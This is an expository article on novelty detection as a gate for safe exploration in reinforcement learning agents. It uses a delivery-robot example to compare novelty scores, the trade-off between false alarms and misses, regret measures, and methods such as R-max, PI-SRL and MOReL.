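# Asymmetric errors in novelty detection for exploring reinforcement learning agents

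## How a novelty detector controls an agent's exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. To learn anything new, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A novelty detector estimates how much the agent's current situation differs from its past experience. Designers can use this estimate to decide when the agent may explore. The agent acts freely in familiar situations, and in novel ones it stops, switches to a behaviour that its designers trust, or asks for help. If the detector wrongly flags a familiar situation as novel, the agent loses time and opportunities to learn, whereas failing to detect a novel situation lets an untested policy act where a mistake may be irreversible.

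### A delivery robot learns its way round

*Prototypical Applications*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) AI textbook, describes a robot that carries parcels around a laboratory building. The floor has four laboratories, many offices, doors that the robot can only push, and a stairway that could damage it. Suppose the robot has just arrived and has no map.

The robot's state at each step consists of its position, whether it is carrying a parcel, and its battery charge. The robot takes an action, such as moving to the next stretch of corridor, picking up a parcel or returning to the charger. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the reward is 1 for each parcel delivered and −0.01 for every step, so that shorter routes give a higher total. A policy is the rule that determines the robot's action in each state. The agent's objective is to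 maximize total reward over the long run, as Sutton and Barto explain in the textbook chapter *Introduction*. A state that brings no positive reward itself, such as the doorway of the mail room, can therefore have a high value because rewards usually follow it.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes these pieces mathematically. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. These probabilities may depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that this is a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. If the robot pushed a door open yesterday and it is still open today, the state must include the door's position.

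The robot does not know p at the start. Suppose it has found a 40-step route from the mail room to an office, which earns it 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 per delivery. An unexplored side corridor might shorten the trip to 25 steps and raise the reward to 0.75, or it might end at the stairway. A robot that only repeats what has worked will never find out. Poole and Mackworth describe the usual remedies in *Exploration and Exploitation*. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action some share of the time, perhaps one step in ten, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Under "optimism in the face of uncertainty", it starts with high estimates for everything it has not tried, so that unexplored places look attractive. Both rules let the robot explore at the top of the stairs as it would anywhere else.

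### The assumption that mistakes can be recovered from

Most of the strong guarantees proved for exploration methods assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an MDP ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under some policy, or informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Textbook examples often have this property. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot, which searches for empty cans in an office, sometimes runs its battery flat. It then receives a penalty of 3, equal to the value of three cans, and continues after someone rescues and recharges it.

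The delivery robot can recover from a wrong turn in the same way, losing a few hundredths of reward. It cannot recover once it is at the foot of the stairs, because a robot on wheels has no action that takes it back up, so it will make no more deliveries. The foot of the stairs is a trap state, a state with poor reward that the agent cannot leave.

The formal guarantees fail here. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) uses the standard measure, the diameter D of an MDP, which is roughly the number of steps the agent needs, on its best policy, to travel between the two states furthest apart. The total loss of UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm, provably grows no faster than about D·S·√(A·T) over T steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D might be 60 on a floor without stairs, but the stairway makes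 it infinite because no policy leads back from the bottom, so the bound no longer limits the loss.

How much this matters depends on how common traps are in real environments. Moldovan and Abbeel hold that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, complain that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by studying only ergodic environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, make the same complaint about nearly all of learning theory. They also argue that training an agent in a laboratory where every error is recoverable does not remove the problem, because a sufficiently general agent will still meet novel situations once it works in the real world.

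### The gate

If the agent cannot avoid novel situations, it can at least treat them differently. A gate is a rule that lets the agent's own policy act in familiar states and does something else in novel ones. Write n(s) for the novelty score of state s, a number for how unlike past experience the state appears to be, and θ for the threshold. At every step the agent goes through four operations:

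1. It computes n(s). For the delivery robot this could be the distance between its present sensor readings and the most similar readings in its record; other scores rest on prediction errors.
2. It compares n(s) with θ.
3. If n(s) is at or below θ, the gate is open and the agent follows its own policy, exploratory moves included. If n(s) is above θ, the gate is closed and the agent holds back.
4. It updates its record of experience, so that a similar state will score lower next time.

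The fourth operation allows the robot to become independent. In its first week, the robot may hold back at every junction, but by the tenth week it may do so only where something has changed.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) tests PI-SRL, an early algorithm of this kind, on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business simulation. The agent keeps a library of cases, each containing a state, an action and an estimate of the reward that follows. A new state counts as known if its distance to the nearest case is at most θ. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action with a little random noise added to look for improvements. In an unknown state, a safe but mediocre controller takes over until the agent returns to a known state. At the end of an episode, the agent updates its library only if the total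 reward came close to the best so far.

Plaut and colleagues use a finer comparison. Their agent has a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do. The agent first works out which action it would take, then measures the distance from its current state to the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action. A junction can be familiar for turning left but novel for going straight on. When the distance exceeds the threshold, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action, and adds the state and action to its record.

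Gates from 2026 vary the pattern. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns the random noise in the actions of a robot policy. Its controller flags a state as novel when the score lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the running mean, which picks out about the most novel tenth of states if the scores follow a bell curve. Each score enters the running statistics only after the comparison, and with a cap; otherwise a run of novel states would stretch the scale and hide itself. In the driving system of *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), novelty moves a threshold that applies to a separate signal, which the paper calls fear. The system measures unfamiliarity C by the error in its prediction of the next state, and sets

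τ = τ_max − ρ(C) · (τ_max − τ_min),

where ρ normalises C against its recent values. Poorly predicted traffic lowers τ, and the safeguards step in sooner.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) has no explicit novelty score. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows for a very large loss, −L. Experience has made that loss improbable in familiar conditions, but the agent cannot rule it out in a novel situation, so its predicted value falls. When the prediction reaches −1 or lower, a mentor takes control.

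### Ways of holding back

The simplest way for an agent to hold back is to stop. Stopping suits a robot in a corridor better than a helicopter in the air. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that people learning to fly model helicopters stay low at first, so that they can shut the machine down and still land it safely. An agent abstains when it declines to run its learned policy and accepts a safe default outcome, such as stopping. A fallback is any behaviour that the designers assume to be safe, and it may also let the agent continue its work at a reduced level. For example, the delivery robot could slowly retrace its path.

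*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists a safe fallback and a call to a human operator as possible responses to an alert. "Out-of-distribution" means unlike the agent's or detector's training data, and many papers use it where others write "novel". Asking a mentor takes the mentor's time, but the answer is added to the record and may make later questions unnecessary.

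An agent can also keep exploring but deviate less from its current behavior. García and Fernández control this with σ, the width of the random noise. At σ = 0, the agent only repeats its stored actions and discovers nothing. A large σ makes it more likely to enter unknown states and, from there, damaging ones. The choice among these responses determines the consequence of a false alarm, which may be a few seconds' delay or a technician having to walk across the building.

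### False alarms and misses

The state is either familiar or novel, and the detector judges it to be one or the other. That gives four outcomes.

| | Detector judges the state familiar: gate open | Detector judges the state novel: gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| **State is familiar** | Correct. The robot drives down a corridor it knows and tries small improvements. | False alarm. The robot stops or calls for help in a corridor it has driven many times. |
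| **State is novel** | Miss. The robot drives onto the stair landing under a policy that has never dealt with one. | Correct. The robot halts at the landing and asks. |

A false alarm is a familiar state that the detector classifies as novel, and a miss is a novel state that it classifies as familiar. Both terms come from detection theory. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar states that are false alarms, and the miss rate is the share of novel states that are misses.

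Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose someone has left a trolley in a corridor that the robot drives through daily. The robot's policy still works there, but the changed view produces a novelty score of 1.4. The landing at the top of the stairs, where the robot has never been, gives sensor readings much like those from any corridor and scores 1.2. With θ = 1, the robot halts at both places, and the halt at the trolley is a false alarm. With θ = 1.5, it drives on at both, and failing to halt at the landing is a miss. No threshold gets both right, because the familiar place has the higher score, so separating them would require a better way of scoring novelty.

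### Regret, and the question of the threshold

Researchers mostly use regret as a common measure for comparing the two errors. Regret is the reward that an agent lost compared with a reference policy, which may be the best possible policy or, in work on asking for help, the mentor's. If a human courier would have earned a reward of 50 in the robot's first week and the robot earned 42, the robot's regret is 8.

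Total regret adds up these losses over all T steps, and average regret divides the total by T. The total can rise while the average falls. For example, if total regret grows as √T, it is 10 after 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. After 10,000 steps it is 100, but the average is only 0.01. Theorists call such growth sublinear and normally count it as success, since the agent's performance per step approaches that of the reference. Plaut and colleagues also require the number of questions to the mentor to grow sublinearly, so that the agent asks less and less often.

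When an error can cause a catastrophe that no later good performance can repair, a vanishing average regret is not enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it for the whole run. If the run again has 10,000 steps, the mentor never fails, and the agent's payoff is 0.01 lower than the mentor's at each step, the average regret is only 0.01. But the agent's chance of finishing unharmed is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is effectively zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to shrink towards zero as the planned length of the run grows, which they achieve by tightening the threshold for longer runs.

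The result also depends on the states in which the agent is compared with the reference. Some definitions compare them only in the states the agent reaches. Under those definitions, a robot at the foot of the stairs accumulates no further regret, because no policy could deliver anything from there. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path, so the robot's regret keeps growing because the courier who stayed upstairs is still collecting reward.

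It is still an open question which error does more harm, under what conditions, and how the answer should set the threshold. Designers have chosen thresholds in quite different ways. García and Fernández leave θ to the user, with some guidelines. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise* uses a cut-off of 1.28, which corresponds to about a tenth of states, regardless of how much harm a false alarm or a miss may do in the task. Plaut and colleagues derive their threshold from the length of the run and the number of dimensions in the state. The delivery robot needs a high threshold at the trolley and a low one at the landing, but it has to apply a threshold before it can tell which of the two it is facing.

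## What makes a state novel, and how that differs from uncertainty and danger

The delivery robot gave the trolley a higher novelty score than the stair landing because it compared raw sensor readings. A different kind of score might have reversed the order. Researchers use at least seven kinds, and each measures how far the current situation, described in a particular way, is from past experience. None of them measures danger, so a gate that relies on one also assumes a link between novelty and danger.

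### Seven scores

The simplest score counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, then

n(s) = 1/√N(s)

falls from 1 at the first visit to 0.1 at the hundredth. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list this formula among the exploration bonuses, extra rewards that draw an agent towards states it has seldom seen. Several novelty scores come from that line of work, and a gate turns them round to make the agent hold back. Counting fails when exact states rarely recur. As Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, points out, an agent in a large state space never visits most states, so a near-copy of a familiar state looks as novel as a wholly strange one.

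García and Fernández's gate uses nearest-neighbour distance, the smallest difference between s and any recorded state s′:

n(s) = min ‖s − s′‖.

Measuring novelty by the distance between states fails when a measurement's scale does not match its importance. If a robot records position in metres and brightness in lux, switching on a lamp changes its recorded state more than driving the length of a corridor does.

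A density score treats rare states as novel. The designer fits a probability density p to past states and computes

n(s) = −log p(s).

A kernel density estimate, for example, places a small bump of width h on each recorded state and averages the bumps. This estimate degrades as the number of dimensions grows or when h is badly chosen, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for novelty detectors.

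The Mahalanobis distance summarises past states by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together:

n(s) = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

For a single measurement, this score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. It fails when past states do not form one roughly elliptical cloud. For example, if the robot's corridor runs around a courtyard, the robot's mean position is in the middle of the courtyard, so the score is zero at a place the robot has never been.

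An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. One, f, compresses the state into fewer numbers, and the other, g, tries to restore it. The score is the restoration error,

n(s) = ‖s − g(f(s))‖².

Networks trained only on familiar states should restore unfamiliar ones badly, but a flexible autoencoder sometimes restores those well too.

The last two scores concern transitions: a state, an action and the state that follows. A dynamics model predicts the next state as ŝ(s, a), and its prediction error is

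n(s, a, s′) = ‖s′ − ŝ(s, a)‖²,

where s′ is now the state that actually followed. The error is also large when the outcome is random or merely hard to learn. For a gate it has a further defect, which is that it becomes available only after the agent has acted. A robot that scores its step off the landing this way gets the result on the stairs.

Ensemble disagreement is available beforehand. The designer trains M dynamics models on different samples of the same data and measures how far their predictions spread around their average s̄:

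n(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ(s, a) − s̄‖².

Where data are scarce, the models tend to extrapolate differently. However, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that this score is calculated without comparing the predictions with what happened. If all the models make the same wrong prediction, the score stays low.

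### Missing data and random outcomes

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as the agent collects more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and no amount of data removes it. A novelty score should reflect epistemic uncertainty, but prediction error includes both kinds.

The standard illustration is the noisy TV. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors finds a television showing white noise. It can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never runs out and the agent stays in front of the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on curious agents. The agent may also produce the noise itself. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018)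 put a television in a simulated maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and confirmed that such noise can disrupt exploration.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured the effect on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The best guess for a random pixel is one half, which is always off by one half, so the error on a random pattern cannot fall below √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent that sought out prediction error had learned almost nothing about the learnable left half. Its model's average error there was 7.11, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

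A gated agent would have the opposite problem. Its score in front of the television would stay high even after a thousand visits, so a false alarm would make it hold back each time, although the place is familiar.

Bhaskara and Wang's remedy is to train a second model, the critic, to predict how much error will remain in each state once learning is complete, and to subtract this prediction from the current error. Their agent's final error was 1.86. The subtraction also removes error that the first model could not reduce for other reasons, such as being too small for the task, which suits an explorer with limited capacity. A gate using the same score would open in states that the agent has visited often but still cannot predict. This is correct by the definition of novelty, since the states are familiar, but it shows that familiarity does not imply competence.

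Burda and colleagues avoid predicting random outcomes. Their method, random network distillation, trains one network to imitate the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The input fully determines the target, so the remaining error should mostly reflect a lack of similar training data. Whether this solves the noisy TV problem depends on the input. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the method's final error was 2.22 when it received the agent's position and 6.84 when it received the pixels. The error was higher with pixels because every noise pattern creates a new image, even in a cell the agent has visited often.

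### A passing anomaly and a lasting change

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) use the word novelty only for permanent changes in what the agent observes or in how the world responds to its actions. They exclude one-off errors in sensors or single transitions. A robot might get an unusual reading from one garbled camera frame or from a door that has been rehung so that it no longer opens when pushed, but only the door would count as novel, because it makes the robot's old experience out of date. The agent may not notice a permanent change for a while, since it may not reach the affected place at once.

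A rare reading doesn't necessarily mean that the environment has changed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier can come from a sparse region of the training data. For example, if the robot meets a crowd in the corridor once a year, this year's crowd is an outlier even though the building hasn't changed.

One reading cannot separate the cases, so detectors for lasting change accumulate evidence. The cumulative-sum method, included in *OOD-RL-Bench*, keeps a running total

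gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the current error, ν its normal mean, and k a small allowance. Take ν = 1, k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 3. A single error of 4 lifts the total to 2.5, and it drains back to zero over the next five normal steps. If the error rises to 2 and stays there, the total grows by 0.5 per step and passes 3 on the seventh step. The method ignores the garbled frame, but it also lets the robot take seven steps in a changed building before the gate closes.

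### Danger

The danger of an action is the probability that it leads to catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues write μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, so the danger is 1 − μ(s, a). An action can be dangerous or safe whatever the novelty score. It can also be dangerous without any uncertainty from missing data, as when an agent knows from long records that the action causes catastrophe half the time.

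A familiar state can still be dangerous. Suppose a technician has steered the delivery robot past the stairs a hundred times. The landing's novelty score, based on visit count, is now 0.1, and the gate is open. If the robot takes a random action one step in ten, and one of its four directions leads over the edge, it has a 1 in 40 chance of falling at each step on the landing.

A state can be novel but harmless, like a room with new wallpaper. Sasikumar gives an example from Q\*bert, a video game in which the player hops across a pyramid of cubes. The second level has different colours but the same aim and structure. An agent with a colour-sensitive novelty score treated the whole level as new and ended with a lower score than an agent that explored by the plain ε-greedy rule. Zollicoffer and colleagues, by contrast, add lava to a simulated room after training. The lava is both novel and deadly,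 which is the kind of case a novelty gate is meant for. They argue that halting can be the right response in high-stakes settings, because a policy trained before the change is no longer reliable.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a cleaner has waxed the floor of a room that the robot knows well. The robot's position, battery charge and camera image are the same as yesterday, so the nearest-neighbour distance is zero. The robot commands a move of 0.5 metres but slides 0.8 metres. Every model in its ensemble predicted 0.5, so there was no disagreement between them. Only the dynamics model's squared error, 0.3² = 0.09, reveals the change, and it can be computed only after the robot has slid.

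*OOD-RL-Bench* simulates this kind of fault by multiplying every change in the state by a constant, to imitate an abrupt change in friction or mass. In a harder variant, the multiplier applies only after one particular action, as if the floor were slippery only when the robot braked. Another test delays the agent's observations by up to ten steps. Each delayed observation is an ordinary state, so a score computed from single states cannot detect the delay.

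Whether the waxed room is novel depends on what the state includes. A Markov state would have to include how slippery the floor is. By that standard, the robot is in a novel state that looks familiar, and a detector that has no information about friction will miss it.

The opposite case is unfamiliar territory where each step is still predictable. The building opens a new wing with the same flooring and corridor width. The dynamics model predicts every move correctly and the ensemble members agree, so both transition scores stay low even though the wing is novel to the robot. Mittag and colleagues designed an "occupancy" score to detect such cases, using the Mahalanobis distance of the state and action taken together. Adding it to their transition score brought no gain in their main tests, but the four faults in those tests corrupted sensor readings or jammed the controls rather than simply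 taking the agent somewhere new. Accurate next-step predictions also do not show that the robot's usual policy is safe in the new wing, since it may lead to a stairway twenty steps on.

Plaut and colleagues raise the third case in defence of an assumption they call local generalization. Write πᵐ(s) for the action the mentor would take in state s. The assumption is that

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

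for some constant L. In words, using the mentor's advice from s′ in a nearby state s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry similar cancer risks, so advice about one should serve for the other. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, the difference of 0.1 mm can cost at most 0.01.

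Now suppose the risk jumps just above 3 mm, so that reusing the advice lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.2. The bound fails for this pair unless L is at least 2 per millimetre, and with L = 2 it still fails for spots of 3 mm and 3.001 mm. If the jump is abrupt, no finite L is large enough for every pair.

Plaut and colleagues reply that the problem is describing the spot by its size alone. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. For example, adding a second coordinate that is 0 up to 3 mm and 2 above it makes the distance about 2, so L = 0.1 suffices. The two spots should therefore count as different only if the risk jumps between them. But the designer must already know where the danger begins to write that coordinate. Plaut and colleagues point out that their agent needs neither the encoding nor L, only a way to find the distance to the nearest recorded state,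 which they think is more tractable. This makes the designer's task easier, but the distances must still be large wherever the risk changes sharply.

### Familiar under which description

How novel a state seems can depend on how it is described, even when the sensors are well chosen. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that relabeling the measurements can reverse which states density scores rank as more novel, even if the density is exactly right. Suppose the robot's battery charge x, between 0 and 1, has density 2x. A charge of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a charge of 0.1 has density 0.2, so the low charge counts as more novel. If the sensor instead reports z = x⁴, which carries the same information, the density of z is the old density divided by the slope 4x³, or 1/(2x²). The low charge now has density 50 and the high charge about 0.6,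 so the high charge counts as more novel. With z = x², the density is 1 everywhere, and no charge is more novel than any other.

The robot's experience is the same in all three cases. The relabelling changes how tightly the scale packs the readings together, which is what density measures. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that designers have to state their prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly, because the data alone do not determine that.

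A learned description can also miss novelty. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance on those features ranked a dog as more novel than a familiar image only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing features to detect one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds, and a designer cannot choose them without examples of what the system will encounter.

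Sasikumar proposes that an agent should measure novelty with the features it already uses to estimate the value of states. In his example, Alice wants to try something new for dinner. She scores the novelty of restaurants by location, so she ends up at yet another Chinese restaurant in a distant suburb. She should compare them by cuisine and quality, which determine whether she enjoys the meal. The Q\*bert agent would have avoided its trouble with colours by following this principle, provided that its value estimates ignored them. The principle has a weakness as a safety measure, because value features reflect what has mattered so far. If no floor has ever been slippery, the robot has had no reason to learn a feature for the shine of wax, and the waxed room will look familiar to it.

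### From novelty to danger, premise by premise

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help in unfamiliar states because models often behave unpredictably there. Spelled out for gates in general, the case for using novelty as a stand-in for danger needs five premises:

1. For each state in its record, the agent knows an action that is safe there.
2. An action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states.
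3. The novelty score is low only when states are similar in the respects that affect risk.
4. Far from the record, nothing limits the risk of the agent's own choice.
5. The fallback or the mentor is safe in those states.

If all five hold, the gate's rule is justified. Under local generalization, with L = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.05, reusing a recorded mentor action instead of asking again lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by at most 0.005.

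The actions in the record may not be safe. An agent that takes an action with a 1% chance of catastrophe 50 times has about a 60% chance of coming through unharmed, so when the agent has learned from its own attempts, a history without accidents is weak evidence of safety. PI-SRL, García and Fernández's algorithm, has to assume that its known states are safe. Even if the recorded actions are safe, an agent that adds random exploration to them can still come to harm, as it could at the top of the stairs.

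When a state is far from any on record, the agent doesn't know whether it is dangerous. This doesn't mean that most novel states are dangerous, and in a building where people often repaint and seldom dig holes, most will be harmless. The argument still favours caution there, but each repainting leads to more unnecessary caution. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure may also stop in front of a fire door, so the safety of the fallback needs checking case by case.

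The argument depends most on its premises about similarity, which the waxed floor violates. Today's state and yesterday's have the same description, so the distance between them is zero, and local generalization requires yesterday's advice to be exactly as safe as today's. But a mentor who could see the wax would have told the robot to slow down. Better sensors or a better encoding can fix a particular case like this one, though designers still need the assumption. Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that without local generalization, an agent cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and the environment's choice of states is not fully adversarial.

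## What each error does to the agent's behaviour

A novelty detector can score something familiar as new, as when it mistakes a repainted building for a new one, or something new as familiar, as when it mistakes a waxed floor for a dry one. Neither error does harm until the agent acts on the score. A high score stops an agent with a novelty gate but attracts one that seeks novelty. A false alarm in a familiar corridor would therefore stop the gated agent but send the novelty-seeking one down the corridor again.

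### The R-max rule

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, turned this attraction into a simple algorithm with a proof behind it. The agent keeps a complete model of its environment from the start, and wherever it lacks data the model contains the best outcome imaginable. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent labels every pair of a state and an action "unknown". In its model, each unknown pair pays Rmax, the highest reward possible in one step, and leads to a fictitious state where every further step also pays Rmax.
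2. It computes the plan with the highest total reward over the next T steps of the model, and follows it.
3. After each action, it records the reward and the state that followed. The first visit replaces the imagined reward with the real one, but in the model the pair still leads to the fictitious state.
4. After m recorded outcomes, the agent relabels the pair "known", replaces the fictitious transition with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

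The number m sets the threshold. With the visit-count score 1/√N, a pair counts as novel while its score is above 1/√m, so a larger m lowers the threshold and more pairs count as novel.

Suppose the delivery robot plans 50 steps ahead and Rmax is 1. Its 40-step route to the office earns 0.60, which falls to 0.50 after ten more steps. The unexplored side corridor begins five steps away. Getting there reduces the total by 0.05, but the model assigns a reward of 1 to each of the remaining 45 steps, for a total of 44.95. The robot leaves the parcel undelivered and heads for the corridor. After one visit the total is still 43.94, so the robot keeps returning until the mth visit. The model then contains the real corridor, and the robot either adopts a 25-step route worth 0.75 or returns to the old one.

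Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that an agent following this rule will, with high probability, come close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof requires m to be about (4·N·T·Rmax/ε)³, where N is the number of states, Rmax the largest reward and ε the tolerated error in average reward. With 100 states, T = 50 steps, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 8 × 10¹⁵ visits to each pair. Designers therefore choose a much smaller m by hand. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) observes that algorithms with such guarantees often over-explore and earn little for a long time, and that researchers who used them in experiments had tuned the parameters until the guarantee no longer applied.

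### When a novelty-seeking agent errs

R-max assumes that the agent always recognises which state it is in, but a robot with a camera may not. If the side corridor looks different at ten levels of daylight and the robot treats each as a separate state, it needs fifty visits instead of five (with m = 5). At 20 steps a visit, the 45 false alarms take 900 steps, enough for 22 trips along the 40-step route. The robot lacks what *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) calls view invariance, the ability to map different images of one state onto that state.

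They also describe the more common way of building in attraction, which has no sharp line between known and unknown. The agent values a state as

V(s) = max [R(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] + β·N(s)],

where the maximum is over actions, γ discounts later rewards, N(s) is here the state's novelty, and β sets how much novelty counts against ordinary reward. Take β = 0.2. A familiar corridor with a spurious novelty of 1 now pays the robot 0.19 per step after the step cost, whereas delivering parcels pays 0.015 per step. The robot will circle in the corridor for as long as the false score lasts.

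When a detector mistakes a familiar state for a novel one, the error usually does not last, because each wasted visit adds to the agent's record of that state and lowers its novelty score. The exception is a source of endless surprises, such as the noisy TV, where the score stays high however often the agent visits.

A miss has the opposite effect and makes the agent stop exploring too early. Suppose the side corridor has a door that the cleaners lock one day in five, and m is 1. If the robot's only visit falls on a locked day, it records that the corridor is always blocked, labels it known, and takes the 40-step route from then on. This loses 0.15 in reward per delivery, or 150 over a thousand deliveries, and nothing the robot experiences on the long route will correct the mistake. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes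 the general pattern, in which behaviour that is only the best found so far reinforces itself because the agent trains on its own experience. With m = 5 and visits on separate days, the chance of finding the door locked every time drops from 20% to 0.03%.

Sun and Huang (2019), in *Can Agents Learn by Analogy?*, measured the effect of m on artificial tasks with 20 states and 10 actions. Over a fixed number of episodes, a higher m lowered R-max's average reward because the agent spent more episodes exploring. They warn that a low m is likely to leave the agent with a very inaccurate model. Their own algorithm uses patterns in the pairs it has tried to fill in those it hasn't, just as someone hurt by jumping from a second-floor window can infer that jumping from the third floor would also hurt. It finished exploring in far fewer episodes than R-max, and its reward afterwards was less than 1%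 lower. An agent can therefore avoid many unnecessary visits with only a small loss of accuracy, at least on tasks like these, which were designed to contain such patterns.

### The same division with the sign reversed

The known/unknown division can also restrain the agent. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used it for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. The method trains four dynamics models on the log and flags a state-action pair as unknown if any two of the predictions differ by more than a threshold. Unknown pairs lead to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large penalty at every step, whereas in R-max's model they lead to a state with maximum reward. MOReL's planner therefore avoids whatever the log does not cover.

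*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, and newer work keeps the construction. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the penalty with an ending that gives zero reward. Whether zero reward keeps an agent away from the unknown depends on its other rewards. The delivery robot loses 0.01 in reward with each step. When its plan is too short to reach an office, ending with zero reward is better than driving on, so the planner would steer towards the unknown.

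For a restrained planner, a false alarm closes off ground it could have used. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their detector will flag some pairs whose outcomes the model predicts correctly, because it clears a pair only when it can guarantee accuracy. They also derive how much this can cost. Leaving other errors aside, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

(2·Rmax/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^τ],

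where τ is the number of steps before the best policy would first enter a flagged pair. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, a flag ten steps into the best route permits a loss of up to 181, on a scale where total reward runs from −100 to 100. A flag 300 steps in permits a loss of only about 10. A false alarm just outside the mail room can therefore ruin the robot's whole plan, while one in a remote store cupboard hardly matters.

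A miss does more damage to a planner than to an agent that wanders at random, because a planner tends to choose routes it has overestimated. Suppose ten untested routes are each worth 0.50, and the robot's estimates are off by anything up to 0.2 in either direction. If the detector flags none of them, the planner compares the highest of the ten estimates with the tested route's value of 0.60. The chance that at least one estimate exceeds 0.60 is about 94%, so the robot will nearly always abandon the tested route for a worse one. Kidambi and colleagues saw something like this when they removed the detector and let the agent plan in its learned model. On three simulated walking and running tasks, performance rose at first and then fell sharply after a few hundred rounds of training, which they attribute to the agent over-exploiting the model. Learning was stable with the detector in place.

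Other offline methods subtract a novelty bonus where an exploring agent would add one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) shows that the place of the subtraction matters. The log contains only actions that somebody took, and their novelty is close to zero, so a penalty on those has no effect. The unfamiliar actions come in when the agent estimates what it could do next. The paper therefore puts the penalty b there and trains the agent towards

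r + γ·max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)],

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state, s′.

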